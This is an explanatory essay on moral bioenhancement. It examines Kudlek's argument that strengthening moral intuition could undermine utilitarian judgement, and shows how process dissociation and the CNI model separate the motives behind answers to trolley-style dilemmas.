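# Moral bioenhancement: should it strengthen moral intuition or moral deliberation?

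## What is moral bioenhancement, and what would it mean to enhance intuition or deliberation?

Moral bioenhancement is the use of biomedical means, such as drugs, brain stimulation or genetic change, to improve people's moral judgement, motives or conduct. Parents, teachers and priests have always tried to make people morally better, and the philosophers who write about moral bioenhancement ask whether medicine could do some of this too, and whether it should. For example, would a pill that moderated a violent temper make someone morally better, and would that person have a good reason to take it?

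Whether a treatment counts as moral enhancement depends partly on how we measure improvement. *Moral enhancement*, an encyclopedia entry by Lisa Forsberg and Thomas Douglas, separates the feature that a treatment alters, such as a tendency to act violently or a capacity for empathy, from the scale used to judge the result, such as how often the person does something impermissible. A drug that makes people gentler will look like an improvement to someone who thinks morality is mostly about not hurting anyone, but it could look like a step backwards to someone who thinks morality is about doing the most good overall.

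### Where the idea came from

The modern debate took shape in 2008, with two papers in the same issue of the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*. One of them, Douglas's *Moral Enhancement* (2008), responds to a popular objection to biomedical enhancement, that enhanced people gain at everyone else's expense. For example, a student who takes a drug to become cleverer beats others to a job. Douglas proposed better motives as an enhancement that avoids this objection, since it would give others little reason to complain. On his definition, a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that one could reasonably expect to leave her with morally better future motives, taken together, than she would otherwise have had.

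Philosophers disagree about which motives are good. Some think the best motive is a belief that comes from correct reasoning, and others put sympathy first. Douglas avoids this disagreement by looking for feelings that interfere with both, which he calls counter-moral emotions. A strong aversion to certain racial groups, for example, can bias someone who is trying to weigh competing claims fairly, and it can also reduce sympathy for members of those groups. An impulse to violent aggression can likewise impair a person's thinking and suppress kinder feelings, though Douglas allows that it is sometimes useful, as when a passer-by has to stop an assault in the street. For some people, having less of such a feeling would be a moral improvement on any plausible theory.

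He thought the science might become possible over the next hundred years or so. Researchers had already linked aggression to a variant of one gene and to the brain's serotonin system, and racial aversion to the amygdala, a part of the brain that helps regulate emotion. He concluded that taking such a pill would probably be morally permissible if a man chose it freely and for good reasons, and if its only effects came from improving his motives.

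The other paper came from Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who thought the matter urgent. According to Gordon and Ragonese's summary in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, they argue that humankind should pursue moral enhancement first because a morally corrupt minority could abuse cognitive enhancement. They also argue that if safe moral enhancement is a long way off, that is a reason to consider opposing further cognitive enhancement in the meantime.

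Persson and Savulescu widened the argument in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) and set out their remedy in the chapter *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*. They argue that human moral feeling has not kept pace with human power. People care most about those close to them, and more about the near future than about the next generation. Their sympathy barely grows with the number of sufferers. They feel responsible for the harm they do, but much less so for harm they fail to prevent or for their small share in harm that millions cause together. These limits did less damage when people could affect only their immediate surroundings. With weapons of mass destruction and a changing climate, the same limits could lead to catastrophe. A democracy cannot make the sacrifices needed to prevent it unless most of its citizens are willing.

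Persson and Savulescu want to keep moral education, but they hope that drugs or genetic engineering could help people take moral doctrines to heart faster. They point out that in the some 2,500 years since the first great moral teachers, moral progress has come nowhere near technological progress. People have adopted better doctrines, about race and sex for example, without fully taking them to heart. Anyone can learn to use a new machine fairly quickly, whereas every generation has to start its moral training again.

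Persson and Savulescu most want to strengthen two dispositions, altruism and a sense of justice. They take altruism to combine the ability to imagine what it is like to be somebody else with a wish for that person to do well for their own sake. The sense of justice shows itself mainly in tit-for-tat, the readiness to return good for good and to resent cheats. They argue that both dispositions have a biological basis, citing in part a study by Björn Wallace and associates of twins who played the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. Identical twins resembled each other closely in the splits they proposed and the splits they would accept, but fraternal twins did not. The study is decent evidence that genes influence how people respond to unfairness, but much weaker evidence that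 a drug could change those responses, and weaker still that it would change them for the better. Persson and Savulescu admitted that research on such drugs was in its infancy.

### Enhancing feeling and enhancing reasoning

Douglas proposes weakening some feelings, and Persson and Savulescu propose strengthening others. Both proposals are forms of motivational enhancement, which is moral bioenhancement that strengthens or weakens feelings and motives, such as sympathy, fairness or aggression. Deliberative enhancement is any intervention that improves the capacities people use in moral reasoning, such as working memory, attention, logic or the ability to imagine others' situations.

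Charitable giving illustrates the difference. Suppose a woman believes she ought to send some of her salary to poor people abroad but never does. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, treat such weakness of will as a lack of motivation, in which she has some sympathy with the global poor but too little to outweigh her wish to spend the money on herself. A drug that increased her capacity for sympathy would be a motivational enhancement. Suppose a man gives generously, but always to the appeal with the saddest photograph. He has enough sympathy but lacks the patience or mental capacity to compare what the same sum would do in different places. A drug that improved his attention and working memory would be a deliberative enhancement.

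A course in statistics might help him just as much, and it would also count as deliberative enhancement, which need not be biomedical. The bioethicist John Harris, a critic of drugs that act directly on emotion, favours the deliberative approach in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. He argues that people should recognise their prejudices, learn to be ashamed of them and not act on them, and that cognitive enhancement probably helps with this. Forsberg and Douglas report a fuller list of targets that Schaefer and Savulescu drew up in 2019: logical competence, conceptual understanding, empirical competence, openness, empathy and freedom from bias.

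Psychologists draw a related distinction between two ways of arriving at a moral judgement. An intuition comes quickly and without conscious reasoning, often with a feeling attached. Deliberation is slow, conscious, effortful reasoning about what to do. The two distinctions will often roughly line up, with motivational enhancement strengthening intuition and deliberative enhancement strengthening deliberation. For example, a person with more sympathy will presumably feel faster and more strongly that it is wrong to walk past someone in pain.

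But the match is only rough. On Douglas's account, a drug that weakened racial aversion would let some people reason better. Persson and Savulescu insist that they want people to feel more sympathy in response to reasons for it, and that a drug which clouded a person's view of others' suffering could not enhance sympathy. Schaefer and Savulescu include empathy, which most people would call a feeling, in their list of things that make for good reasoning. So we would need experiments, rather than definitions, to find out whether a particular drug would tip people towards intuition.

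### The switch and the footbridge

The usual test cases come from moral philosophy and involve a conflict between two theories, utilitarianism and deontology. Utilitarianism is the view that the amount of well-being is what ultimately matters morally, with everyone's counting equally. It is the best-known form of consequentialism, the view that only consequences ultimately matter. Deontology puts moral rules first, usually rules about rights and duties, and so forbids some acts that would have the best results.

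In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can save them by hitting a switch that diverts the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a footbridge over the track, next to a large stranger. The only way to save the five is to push the stranger off. He will die, and his body will stop the trolley. Psychologists call cases like these, in which harming one person would save several, sacrificial dilemmas.

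People treat the switch and footbridge cases differently, even though the arithmetic is identical. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers collected from 70,000 people through a website. On average across the countries, 81% of participants chose to sacrifice one person at the switch and 51% on the footbridge, and the switch figure was higher in every country. The participants were volunteers, and an estimated third were young, college-educated men, so the ordering is more reliable than the exact percentages. The footbridge result also differs from older accounts, which tend to report a consensus against pushing.

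Awad and colleagues point to two differences that could explain the gap. On the footbridge, the stranger's death is the means of saving the five, whereas at the switch the one death is a side effect. The footbridge case also requires the bystander to use physical force on the stranger.

In this research, a utilitarian answer accepts a harm that saves more people, and a deontological answer rejects it. The labels describe the answer, not the person's reasons for it. Joshua Greene says explicitly in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* that he sorts judgements by the conclusion they favour, whoever makes them. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson is a deontologist, but she thinks it acceptable to turn the trolley at the switch, so she gives the utilitarian answer in that case. Someone who refuses, out of horror, to push a person in front of the trolley gives the deontological answer, even without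 thinking about rights or duties.

Greene, a psychologist, explains the pattern with a dual-process account, on which moral judgement comes from both automatic and controlled processes. The thought of shoving a man to his death quickly triggers emotional alarm, which favours the deontological answer. The thought of hitting a switch triggers much less alarm, leaving room for slower reasoning about costs and benefits, which favours the utilitarian answer. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene (2013) compares the brain to a camera with automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and a manual mode, which is flexible but inefficient. He thinks good moral judgement needs both. Psychologists still dispute the evidence for the dual-process account.

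### A standard of rightness and a way of deciding

If Greene is right, a drug that strengthened our alarm-like emotional responses would lead people to give fewer utilitarian answers. It is not obvious that a utilitarian should object to this, because utilitarians disagree about how people should try to do good. Direct utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if and only if it produces the most well-being. Indirect utilitarianism is the view that we should follow the rules, motives or dispositions that produce the most well-being overall, even when a different act would produce more in a particular case.

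Imagine a doctor who, over a career, gets a hundred chances to spare a seriously ill patient some distress with a comforting lie. In sixty cases the lie would do one unit of good, because the patient sleeps better and nothing else changes. In the other forty the patient finds out, or puts off making a will, and the lie does two units of harm. The doctor can't tell beforehand which cases are which. Lying every time would do sixty units of good and eighty of harm, which is twenty units worse than never lying. These totals leave out the patients who hear about the lies and stop believing good news. A doctor who could pick out the sixty would do better than one who never lied, but tired people who want to escape an awkward conversation are bad at picking them out. So a doctor who cares only about well-being has good reason to adopt a rule against lying and not reconsider it at each bedside.

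Philosophers use cases like this to separate a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which a person uses to work out what to do. A utilitarian can hold that well-being is the only criterion and still advise people not to calculate it when making decisions. Ord (2005), in *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, describes this as many consequentialists' reply to the charge that their theory defeats itself. They recommend deciding in whatever way leads to the best outcome, which may not be constant calculation.

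Utilitarians can still disagree about the sixty occasions on which the lie would have helped. Act-consequentialists judge each act by its own results. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, notes that they deny rules any role in the criterion of rightness, even if they rely on rules to decide. For them, the honest doctor does the wrong thing on those sixty occasions, though the habit of honesty is well worth having. Rule-consequentialists build the rules into the criterion itself, so on their view the doctor does the right thing every time. Writers use the word "indirect" for both positions. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, applies it to the separation of decision procedure from criterion, a view he associates with R. M. Hare and Peter Railton. Kudlek (2021), in *On the uneasy alliance between moral bioenhancement and utilitarianism*, applies it to theories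 on which the rightness of an act depends on rules or motives.

Some moral intuitions may work rather like the doctor's rule. They are quick and hard to argue with in the moment, and they could serve people well overall while going wrong in particular cases. Others may simply go wrong. Kudlek argues that moral bioenhancement that strengthens intuition could make people worse at utilitarian decision-making. If it does, would that be a loss even by utilitarian standards?

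## How does the argument run that strengthening intuition undermines utilitarian judgement?

Kudlek's argument, published in *Bioethics* in 2021, mainly concerns the motivational enhancement that Persson and Savulescu (2017) defend in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*. This enhancement would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. Writers on enhancement often seem to assume that a utilitarian would welcome it. Kudlek thinks they are partly right, and the first half of her paper presents the utilitarian case for enhancement.

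### The case in favour

A utilitarian ought to count a stranger's well-being as heavily as her own child's and prevent suffering whenever she can, in any creature that can suffer. Hardly anyone lives like this, including many people who think they should. Kudlek attributes much of this shortfall to weak moral motivation and quotes John Stuart Mill's demand that a utilitarian be "as strictly impartial as a disinterested and benevolent spectator". A treatment that widened people's concern beyond friends and family would bring them closer to that ideal. Someone who already gives to charity, for example, would give more. If the treatment reduced crime and violence, it would also reduce suffering, which utilitarians care about whatever its cause.

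Kudlek then asks whether the treatment would be optimific, meaning that it would produce at least as much net well-being as anything else we could do. Doing nothing seems bad to her, because environmental damage will make life worse if people carry on as they are. Moral education has achieved a lot over the centuries, but it works slowly, and it would be enough only if people already cared a good deal about being moral. Cognitive enhancement might help people understand a problem like climate change, but people often know what is right and don't do it. She also shares Persson and Savulescu's worry that people would abuse cognitive enhancement.

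Utilitarians accept harm for the sake of a larger benefit, so they could favour enhancement even if it did some damage to people's freedom or autonomy. If it were the best option available, they would think it wrong not to use it.

The comparison is a bit unfair to the alternatives, though. Kudlek assumes that enhancement would achieve its goals, so she compares a drug that works as its advocates hope with schools as they actually are. Persson and Savulescu do not promise that it would work, and they want to combine the treatment with moral education and reforms of laws and institutions, so a utilitarian would have to compare whole packages of measures. Good schools and a mild drug might do better together than either alone, or the drug might add so little that the money would do more good elsewhere.

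### From commonsense morality to deontological answers

The argument starts from the differences between utilitarianism and commonsense morality, the widely shared view that we must not harm the innocent, should favour those close to us and should give people what they deserve. Drawing on work by Guy Kahane and colleagues, Kudlek describes two of these differences. Utilitarians put no limits on how we may pursue total well-being, so they sometimes accept harming one person to help others. They also want us to maximise the well-being of all sentient beings, which many people find far too demanding.

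Kudlek doesn't number the steps of her argument, but it comes to this:

1. Moral bioenhancement, as Persson and Savulescu propose it, strengthens parts of commonsense morality.
2. Commonsense morality works mostly through quick, intuitive judgements.
3. Intuitive judgements tend towards deontological answers, and careful reflection tends towards utilitarian ones.
4. So moral bioenhancement moves people away from utilitarian judgement.
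5. Utilitarians should count it as a loss when people rely less on rational reflection.
6. So utilitarians have reason to doubt that moral bioenhancement would do the most good.

Premises 1, 2 and 3 are empirical claims about what a treatment would do and how moral judgement works. Researchers could in principle test them by giving people the treatment and seeing how they judge. Premise 5 is normative, so no experiment could settle it.

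Whether premise 1 is true depends on what exactly Persson and Savulescu propose. Kudlek quotes a passage in which they call their aim a "rather modest extension of commonsense morality". In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, however, they expect reasoning to change that morality a good deal. They want people to reason about how far altruism should reach, and they think it may have to reach all sentient animals. They also want people to reason about whether justice consists in desert, rights or equality, and whether two deontological principles are sound. One is the act-omission doctrine, on which doing harm is harder to justify than failing to help. The other is the doctrine of double effect, on which it may be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect, as in the switch case, when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means, as in the footbridge case.

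Persson and Savulescu expect the reasoning to lead to a much more demanding morality, in which it would be gravely wrong for rich people not to relieve poverty. They want the drug to help people live up to it. If all this worked, enhanced people would be much closer to utilitarianism than most people are today.

But a drug acts on the feelings people have when they take it, whether or not they have done the reasoning. Philosophers have argued about the act-omission doctrine for decades without settling it, and people who took the drug in the meantime would presumably get stronger versions of their present attitudes. One of Persson and Savulescu's own arguments also supports premise 1. They worry that killing with modern weapons is psychologically easy because the killer is far away and doesn't see the blood, and they want stronger sympathy and a stronger sense of justice to make up for the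 missing repulsion. That would make killing at a distance feel more like killing by hand. In the trolley cases, hitting the switch would start to feel like pushing the man off the footbridge, and probably fewer people would hit it.

The philosopher Gligorov criticises premise 2. Persson and Savulescu, followed by Kudlek, describe commonsense morality as a set of dispositions to react in certain ways. Gligorov thinks it is instead more like a scientific theory, with claims that people can test against experience. If she is right, ordinary people who came to think slavery wrong were partly correcting a mistaken view, and a drug that strengthened gut reactions would strengthen only part of commonsense morality.

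Kudlek bases premise 3 on the dual-process account, for which the evidence is mixed. *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, a 2026 psychology paper, notes that researchers have not consistently replicated the link between deliberation and utilitarian answers, and that the link between intuition and moral rules is often small.

Even if all three empirical premises were true, step 4 would not quite follow, because strengthening a feeling does not necessarily make someone rely on feeling more. Persson and Savulescu define moral enhancement as strengthening a person's disposition to try to do what she thinks she ought to do. A convinced utilitarian who took a drug with that effect would still work out what to do by counting well-being, and would be more likely to act on the answer.

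It also matters which feeling the drug strengthens. Imagine a man on the footbridge whose concern for the five people on the track has a strength of 6 and whose horror at pushing the stranger has a strength of 10, though feelings probably don't add up this neatly. He refuses to push. A drug that doubled only his horror, to 20, would make him refuse more firmly. A drug that doubled only his concern for the five, to 12, would lead him to push. If a drug doubled both, he would still refuse, and would probably feel worse about it. All three drugs strengthen a quick moral feeling, but only the second makes a utilitarian answer more likely.

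Kudlek offers two ways to soften the concern that strengthening intuition undermines utilitarian judgement. One is to add deliberative enhancement, so that people's reasoning improves along with their feelings. The other is to say that commonsense morality has good results in the long run, so an indirect utilitarian can approve of strengthening it. In that case, she writes, there was never a conflict. She still thinks the conflict appears when we consider what stronger altruism and a stronger sense of justice would do in practice.

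### Altruism that stays close to home

Persson and Savulescu explain in evolutionary terms why sympathy favours those close to us. A child shares half of each parent's genes, so a parent who cares for her child cares for someone with genes like her own. People also grow fond of those they meet and cooperate with every day, and can feel strong compassion for someone suffering in front of them.

Kudlek worries that a drug that strengthened sympathy would also strengthen its partiality. Parents with enhanced altruism might prefer a small gain for their own children to a massive gain for a great many others. Persson and Savulescu admit some frustration that oxytocin, a hormone that promotes trust and generosity, may do so only towards members of a person's own group.

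The worry about partial altruism would remain even if psychologists abandoned the dual-process account's link between intuition and deontological answers, because people can be partial when they deliberate too. A mother could deliberate for weeks about how to get her daughter into a slightly better school and never think about anyone else's children.

Whether partiality does any damage depends on what the extra altruism replaces. Suppose a mother has £100 a month to spare. She spends £70 on herself and £25 on her children, and gives £5 to a charity for children abroad. On one drug she spends £30 on herself and £60 on her children, and gives £10 to the charity. The gap between her spending on her own children and her giving to the charity grows from £20 to £50, but the children abroad get twice as much, so a utilitarian would probably approve. On another drug she still spends £70 on herself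 but moves the £5 from the charity to her own children. That is almost certainly a loss in utilitarian terms, because £5 does more good for a very poor child than for hers.

Persson and Savulescu seem to hope for something like the first drug. They think careful reflection can make people feel somewhat more for a larger group of sufferers than for a smaller one, provided they have enough sympathy not to use it all up on those nearest to them. If so, people with a big enough increase in sympathy might eventually feel it for strangers too. This is only a conjecture, though, and oxytocin is not an encouraging precedent.

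Kudlek softens this concern in three ways. She imagines a negligent parent whom the treatment makes more altruistic towards her own children. If nobody outside the family is affected, well-being increases and a utilitarian should approve. Enhancement might also go along with reasoning that undermines race and sex as grounds for caring less about someone. Finally, she suggests distinguishing "utilitarian" from "utile", where a utile change does more good for others, even if only for a restricted set of people. I think a utilitarian would find this last suggestion less helpful than the other two, because they would still ask what happened to everybody outside the set.

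### Justice at the expense of well-being

Persson and Savulescu add justice to altruism because some people could still be much better off than others in a world with the largest possible sum of well-being, and many of us would find that unfair. They leave justice undefined, assuming only that people want to do what they think is just, and they propose to strengthen that desire.

Kudlek objects that most people's idea of justice differs from a utilitarian's. On the utilitarian conception Kudlek describes, just acts are those that maximise well-being. Persson and Savulescu themselves write that common sense is "firmly wedded to deserts and rights". They trace the idea of desert to tit-for-tat, and that of rights to how fiercely animals defend themselves, their territory and their food. Someone who already feels that it is unfair to sacrifice one person for many would feel this more strongly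 after moral bioenhancement.

The conflict also comes up in less dramatic cases. Suppose an elderly prisoner is too ill to hurt anyone, and releasing him would embolden no other criminal and would free some money for a hospital. If only well-being counts, he should be released. Someone with a strong sense of desert may feel that he has not served his time, and a drug that strengthened this feeling would make her harder to persuade that he should go free.

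Kudlek's example, like the doctor's, is a comforting lie, but told to a friend. Act utilitarians have to tell it if it does the most good, even when that is unjust to the friend, whereas indirect utilitarians keep to their rule. A person with an enhanced sense of justice will be more inclined to do what seems just to her, so she will behave more like an indirect utilitarian than an act utilitarian. Kudlek thinks that strengthening altruism at the same time wouldn't help and might make things worse, since the person would have two stronger, conflicting desires.

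She allows that just acts will sometimes also maximise well-being, but she thinks this would be "merely a matter of chance". She also allows that a more sophisticated technology that fine-tuned motives and deliberation together might avoid some of the trouble.

A utilitarian has reason to worry about this, but Persson and Savulescu may not, because they count justice as a goal alongside well-being and so already accept that the two will sometimes conflict. How much justice and well-being conflict also depends on what people believe about justice when they take the drug. Someone who thinks justice means equality might become keener to tax the rich and help the poor, which could well increase total well-being, since a given sum usually does more for a poor person. The drug might instead make someone who thinks people deserve whatever they earn keener to cut taxes.

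### "Would", "could" and "by chance"

Kudlek writes in her abstract that enhancement "could undermine utilitarian moral judgment", but in her introduction she writes that its effects on such judgement would be a matter of chance, neither reliable nor systematic. Her argument about intuition, if it worked, would support the stronger claim that enhancement would generally undermine utilitarian judgement.

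Suppose a thousand people take the drug, and researchers compare their judgements before and after with those of a perfect utilitarian. If enhancement *would* undermine utilitarian judgement, average agreement with the utilitarian falls, and it falls again when someone repeats the study. If enhancement only *could* do so, some people agree less in some situations, such as a mother who moves her last £5 from the charity to her own children, but average agreement might still rise. If agreement is a matter of chance, knowing that someone took the drug doesn't help us predict whether she will agree more or less than before. The "would" and "chance" claims can't both be true of the same drug, because if the drug consistently lowers agreement, knowing that someone took it does help us predict the change.

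Kudlek's examples best support the claim that strengthening moral intuition could undermine utilitarian judgement. That is a fairly weak claim, since a philosophy degree could do the same. It is enough to rebut the assumption that more altruism automatically makes people better utilitarians, but not to show that utilitarians should oppose the treatment.

She also moves from judgement to results when she writes that chance effects on judgement could undermine the best utilitarian outcomes. Someone could judge less like a utilitarian and still do more good. For example, the treatment might make a woman surer that she would never push a stranger off a footbridge, a choice she will almost certainly never face, and also lead her to start giving a tenth of her salary to malaria prevention.

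This matters for Kudlek's final verdict that direct utilitarians are unlikely to support moral bioenhancement, whereas indirect utilitarians may have good reason to. Her reason is that the treatment changes character, and indirect utilitarians judge acts by the rules or motives behind them. But giving someone a drug is an act, and direct utilitarians will judge it like any other, by whether it produces the most well-being. Kudlek applied this test in the first half of her paper, and enhancement seemed to pass. Direct utilitarians could therefore reject premise 5, that less reliance on reflection is a loss in itself, and support the treatment because they expect it to do more good than harm.

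Kudlek's contrast is still partly right. A direct utilitarian who supported the drug would have to admit that it will lead people to do some wrong things, such as refusing the kind lie, and an indirect utilitarian would not. But an indirect utilitarian would not automatically support the drug either. If it made people care more about their own group and less about everyone else, those dispositions would hardly do the most good. So support for the drug seems to depend more on its effects than on which kind of utilitarian is judging it.

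The 2021 survey *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* found that members of the public who leaned towards utilitarianism had more positive attitudes to moral bioenhancement than those who leaned towards deontology, and were more willing to make it compulsory for a whole population. However, they may not have considered Kudlek's objections to it.

### Replies and later work

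No one seems to have published a direct reply to Kudlek, but others have addressed closely related questions. In *Moral bioenhancements and the future of utilitarianism*, published a month after Kudlek's paper, Lara (2021) points out that utilitarians escaped many objections by conceding that people, given their limitations, do the most good by habitually following rules. He asks whether neuro-enhancements that removed some of these limitations would undermine that concession. For example, if a drug enabled a doctor to distinguish harmless comforting lies from harmful ones, she would have less need for a rule against comforting lies. So an indirect utilitarian might support strengthening intuitions today but change her mind once deliberative enhancement became good enough.

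Nicholas Agar raised a broader worry in *Moral Bioenhancement and the Utilitarian Catastrophe* (2014), arguing that moral bioenhancement is more likely to worsen the threats from climate change and weapons of mass destruction than to reduce them. He thinks normal moral judgement depends on a balance between several capacities, and that biomedical treatments would upset it by strengthening only some of them. *Is moral bioenhancement dangerous?*, a reply in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, objects that a person can be unusually strong in one aspect of morality without judging worse. Kudlek's partial parent seems to support Agar, since her sympathy has grown but her impartiality has not.

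Kudlek's later work is more open to enhancement than the 2021 paper might suggest. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, proposes judging each treatment by whether it is coherent and would work, whether it conflicts with basic moral values, and how it would affect equality and justice. Her example is Jane, who is planning a terrorist attack and agrees to have her altruism and sense of justice strengthened. Jane might see that the attack is wrong and call it off, or she might become more devoted to her cause. The effect would depend on what she already believes, and strengthening people's sense of justice in general has the same problem.

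In the same paper, Kudlek is more favourable towards treatments that would improve people's reasoning without committing them to particular conclusions. She also discusses a proposal from Brian Earp, Thomas Douglas and Julian Savulescu to improve people's control over their empathy, so that they can feel it when it is morally desirable and suppress it otherwise. She thinks the proposal avoids many of the usual objections but is empirically too speculative. Her doctoral dissertation, *The ethical analysis of moral bioenhancement* (2022), concludes that whether such treatments are permissible will depend on contingent factors, and that we have no decisive reason to rule them out.

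More recently she has written about nudges, mild influences that change behaviour by triggering mental shortcuts, such as making the vegetarian meal the default in a cafeteria. Ivanković and Kudlek (2025), in *Nudges, norms and moral progress*, argue that such nudges are compatible with moral progress if they improve people's behaviour without making their moral reasoning or beliefs worse. They even count saving limited mental effort as a point in a nudge's favour. This suggests a less strict standard than premise 5, because on their view an influence can work through quick, unreflective processes and still be acceptable if it leaves people's reasoning no worse.

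The standard is still not utilitarian. Ivanković and Kudlek consider a nudge that greatly increased donations to charity but made people engage very slightly less with the reasons for giving. They decline to call it clearly compatible with moral progress, because they doubt that we can weigh gains in behaviour against losses in reasoning. A utilitarian could at least start weighing them by asking how many people the extra donations helped and how much harm the weaker reasoning was likely to do later.

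## What does a "utilitarian" answer to a dilemma measure?

On Kudlek's argument, people whose intuitions grew stronger would give fewer utilitarian answers. Suppose an experiment found this, and people who took a new drug were less willing to push the stranger off the footbridge. The count of "push" answers wouldn't show that the drug had made them care less about total well-being, because people can give the same answer for very different reasons.

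Two people might both say they would push a stranger to their death to save five people on the track. One feels sick at the thought of killing the stranger but can't stop thinking about the five. The other doesn't much mind what happens to the stranger and sees no reason to refuse, since five is more than one. The experimenter records two utilitarian answers. If a drug then made the second person care about the stranger, he might change his answer to "don't push". The experimenter would record a loss of utilitarian judgement, even though the man now cares about more people than before.

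Refusals are just as ambiguous. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, point out that in these dilemmas the utilitarian option typically involves doing something and the deontological option doing nothing. They suggest a variation in which a man is about to fall off the footbridge. His fall would kill him and stop the trolley, but you could grab his arm. Someone who wants to protect the man and someone who just prefers to stay out of things will both refuse to push him in the original case, but only the first will grab his arm in this one.

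### Process dissociation

One way to separate the motives is to add a second kind of dilemma. Conway and Gawronski (2013) did this in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, using process dissociation, a technique from memory research. The harmful act does more good than harm in incongruent dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, but not in congruent ones, such as pushing a man to his death to stop a trolley from denting a parked car. Someone who cares only about outcomes will accept the harm in incongruent dilemmas and reject it in congruent ones, while someone who is only averse to harm will reject it in both.

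The method gives each person two scores. U is the probability that outcomes settle the person's answer, and D is the probability that the person rejects the harm when outcomes don't settle it. The probability of rejecting harm is therefore U + (1 − U) × D in congruent dilemmas and (1 − U) × D in incongruent ones, so U is the first probability minus the second.

Suppose Anna and Ben each accept the harm in half of the incongruent dilemmas. Anna rejects it in 90% of the congruent ones, and Ben in 60%. Anna's U is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her D is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. Ben's U is 0.1 and his D is about 0.56. A count of "push" answers would make them look equally utilitarian, but Anna is much more responsive to outcomes and also more reluctant to harm people, and these two tendencies offset each other in the count.

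Conway and Gawronski found that a manipulation meant to increase empathy raised D and left U unchanged, whereas a distracting mental task lowered only U. The empathy result matters for moral bioenhancement because Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen sympathy. If a drug worked the same way, people who took it would push less often and would still care about the five as much as before. But one laboratory manipulation is weak evidence about a drug that someone might take for years.

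Process dissociation also leaves one of the ambiguities unresolved. All its dilemmas are about whether to commit a harmful act, so someone who always prefers not to act will get a high D score, even if moral rules mean little to him.

### Consequences, norms and inaction

*Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) added cases in which a moral norm requires action. Its CNI model has parameters for sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction over action (I). Each runs from 0 to 1, and an I of 0.5 means no preference between action and inaction.

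Every scenario comes in four versions. In one scenario, you run a hospital in a developing country, and a foreign student who volunteers there has caught a rare and very contagious virus. In two of the versions, the only medication that can stop the virus from spreading would kill the student, who has an immune deficiency, and you must decide whether to give it to her. In the other two, she will die unless you send her home for treatment, which could spread the virus. In each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only severe stomach cramps in the other. The scenario is based on the case of Kent Brantly, an American doctor who caught Ebola in Liberia in 2014 and whose return home for treatment was controversial.

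The model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, the person does whatever has the better consequences. If consequences don't settle the answer, the person follows the norm with probability N. The norm forbids killing the student and requires saving her. If the norm doesn't settle the answer either, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

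The version with the fatal medication and the deadly virus has the same structure as the footbridge case. A person acts in it if consequences decide, or if neither consequences nor norms decide and the person acts anyway. The chance of acting is therefore C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). For someone with C = 0.20, N = 0.30 and I = 0.50, that is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.48.

Now suppose three drugs each change one parameter. The first raises N to 0.50, the second raises I to 0.64 and the third lowers C to 0.08. The table gives the chance of acting in each version.

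| | Kill the student to stop a deadly virus | Kill the student to stop stomach cramps | Save the student and risk spreading a deadly virus | Save the student and risk spreading stomach cramps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| N rises to 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| I rises to 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| C falls to 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

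A researcher who used only trolley-style dilemmas would see just the first column, where all three drugs lower the chance of acting from 0.48 to about 0.40. However, only the third drug makes people less concerned about consequences. C, the gap between the first two columns, stays at 0.20 with the first two drugs but falls to 0.08 with the third. The first drug instead makes people keener to save the student, and the second makes them less willing to act at all.

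Real estimates can resemble these invented ones. *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction*, a study of Chinese adults, estimated C at 0.12, N at 0.25 and I at 0.45 for the whole sample, which also gives a 0.48 chance of acting in the standard dilemma. Participants with an internet addiction had a lower N than the comparison group (0.20 against 0.36), but the groups did not differ reliably in C. So if people with an internet addiction are more willing to accept sacrifices, it is probably not because they care more about the greater good.

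Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies that used the model, on topics from stress to testosterone. When they pooled the studies of psychopathic traits, they found a correlation of −0.45 with N, −0.15 with C and −0.16 with I. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) People with more psychopathic traits therefore seem to accept sacrifices mainly because norms against harm matter less to them. Consequences for the greater good may also matter slightly less to them.

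In data from 702 Polish participants, they also found that C predicted people's answers better at the switch than on the footbridge, and that N predicted them better on the footbridge. So if a drug made people less willing to push, that would be weaker evidence that it reduced their concern for consequences than if it made them less willing to hit the switch.

The wording of the question also matters. People gave more weight to norms when asked whether an act was acceptable, but leaned more towards inaction when asked whether they would do it. These two effects can cancel out in an ordinary trolley study, which could wrongly suggest that the wording made no difference.

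### Do the parameters measure what their names suggest?

Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin, the model's most persistent critics, object in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* that it requires a substantial number of "perverse" answers that go against both consequences and norms. The person in the worked example has a 0.28 chance of killing the student just to spare other people stomach cramps. With the Chinese estimates, the chance of acting in such cases averages 0.36. It is hard to believe that so many people would knowingly do this.

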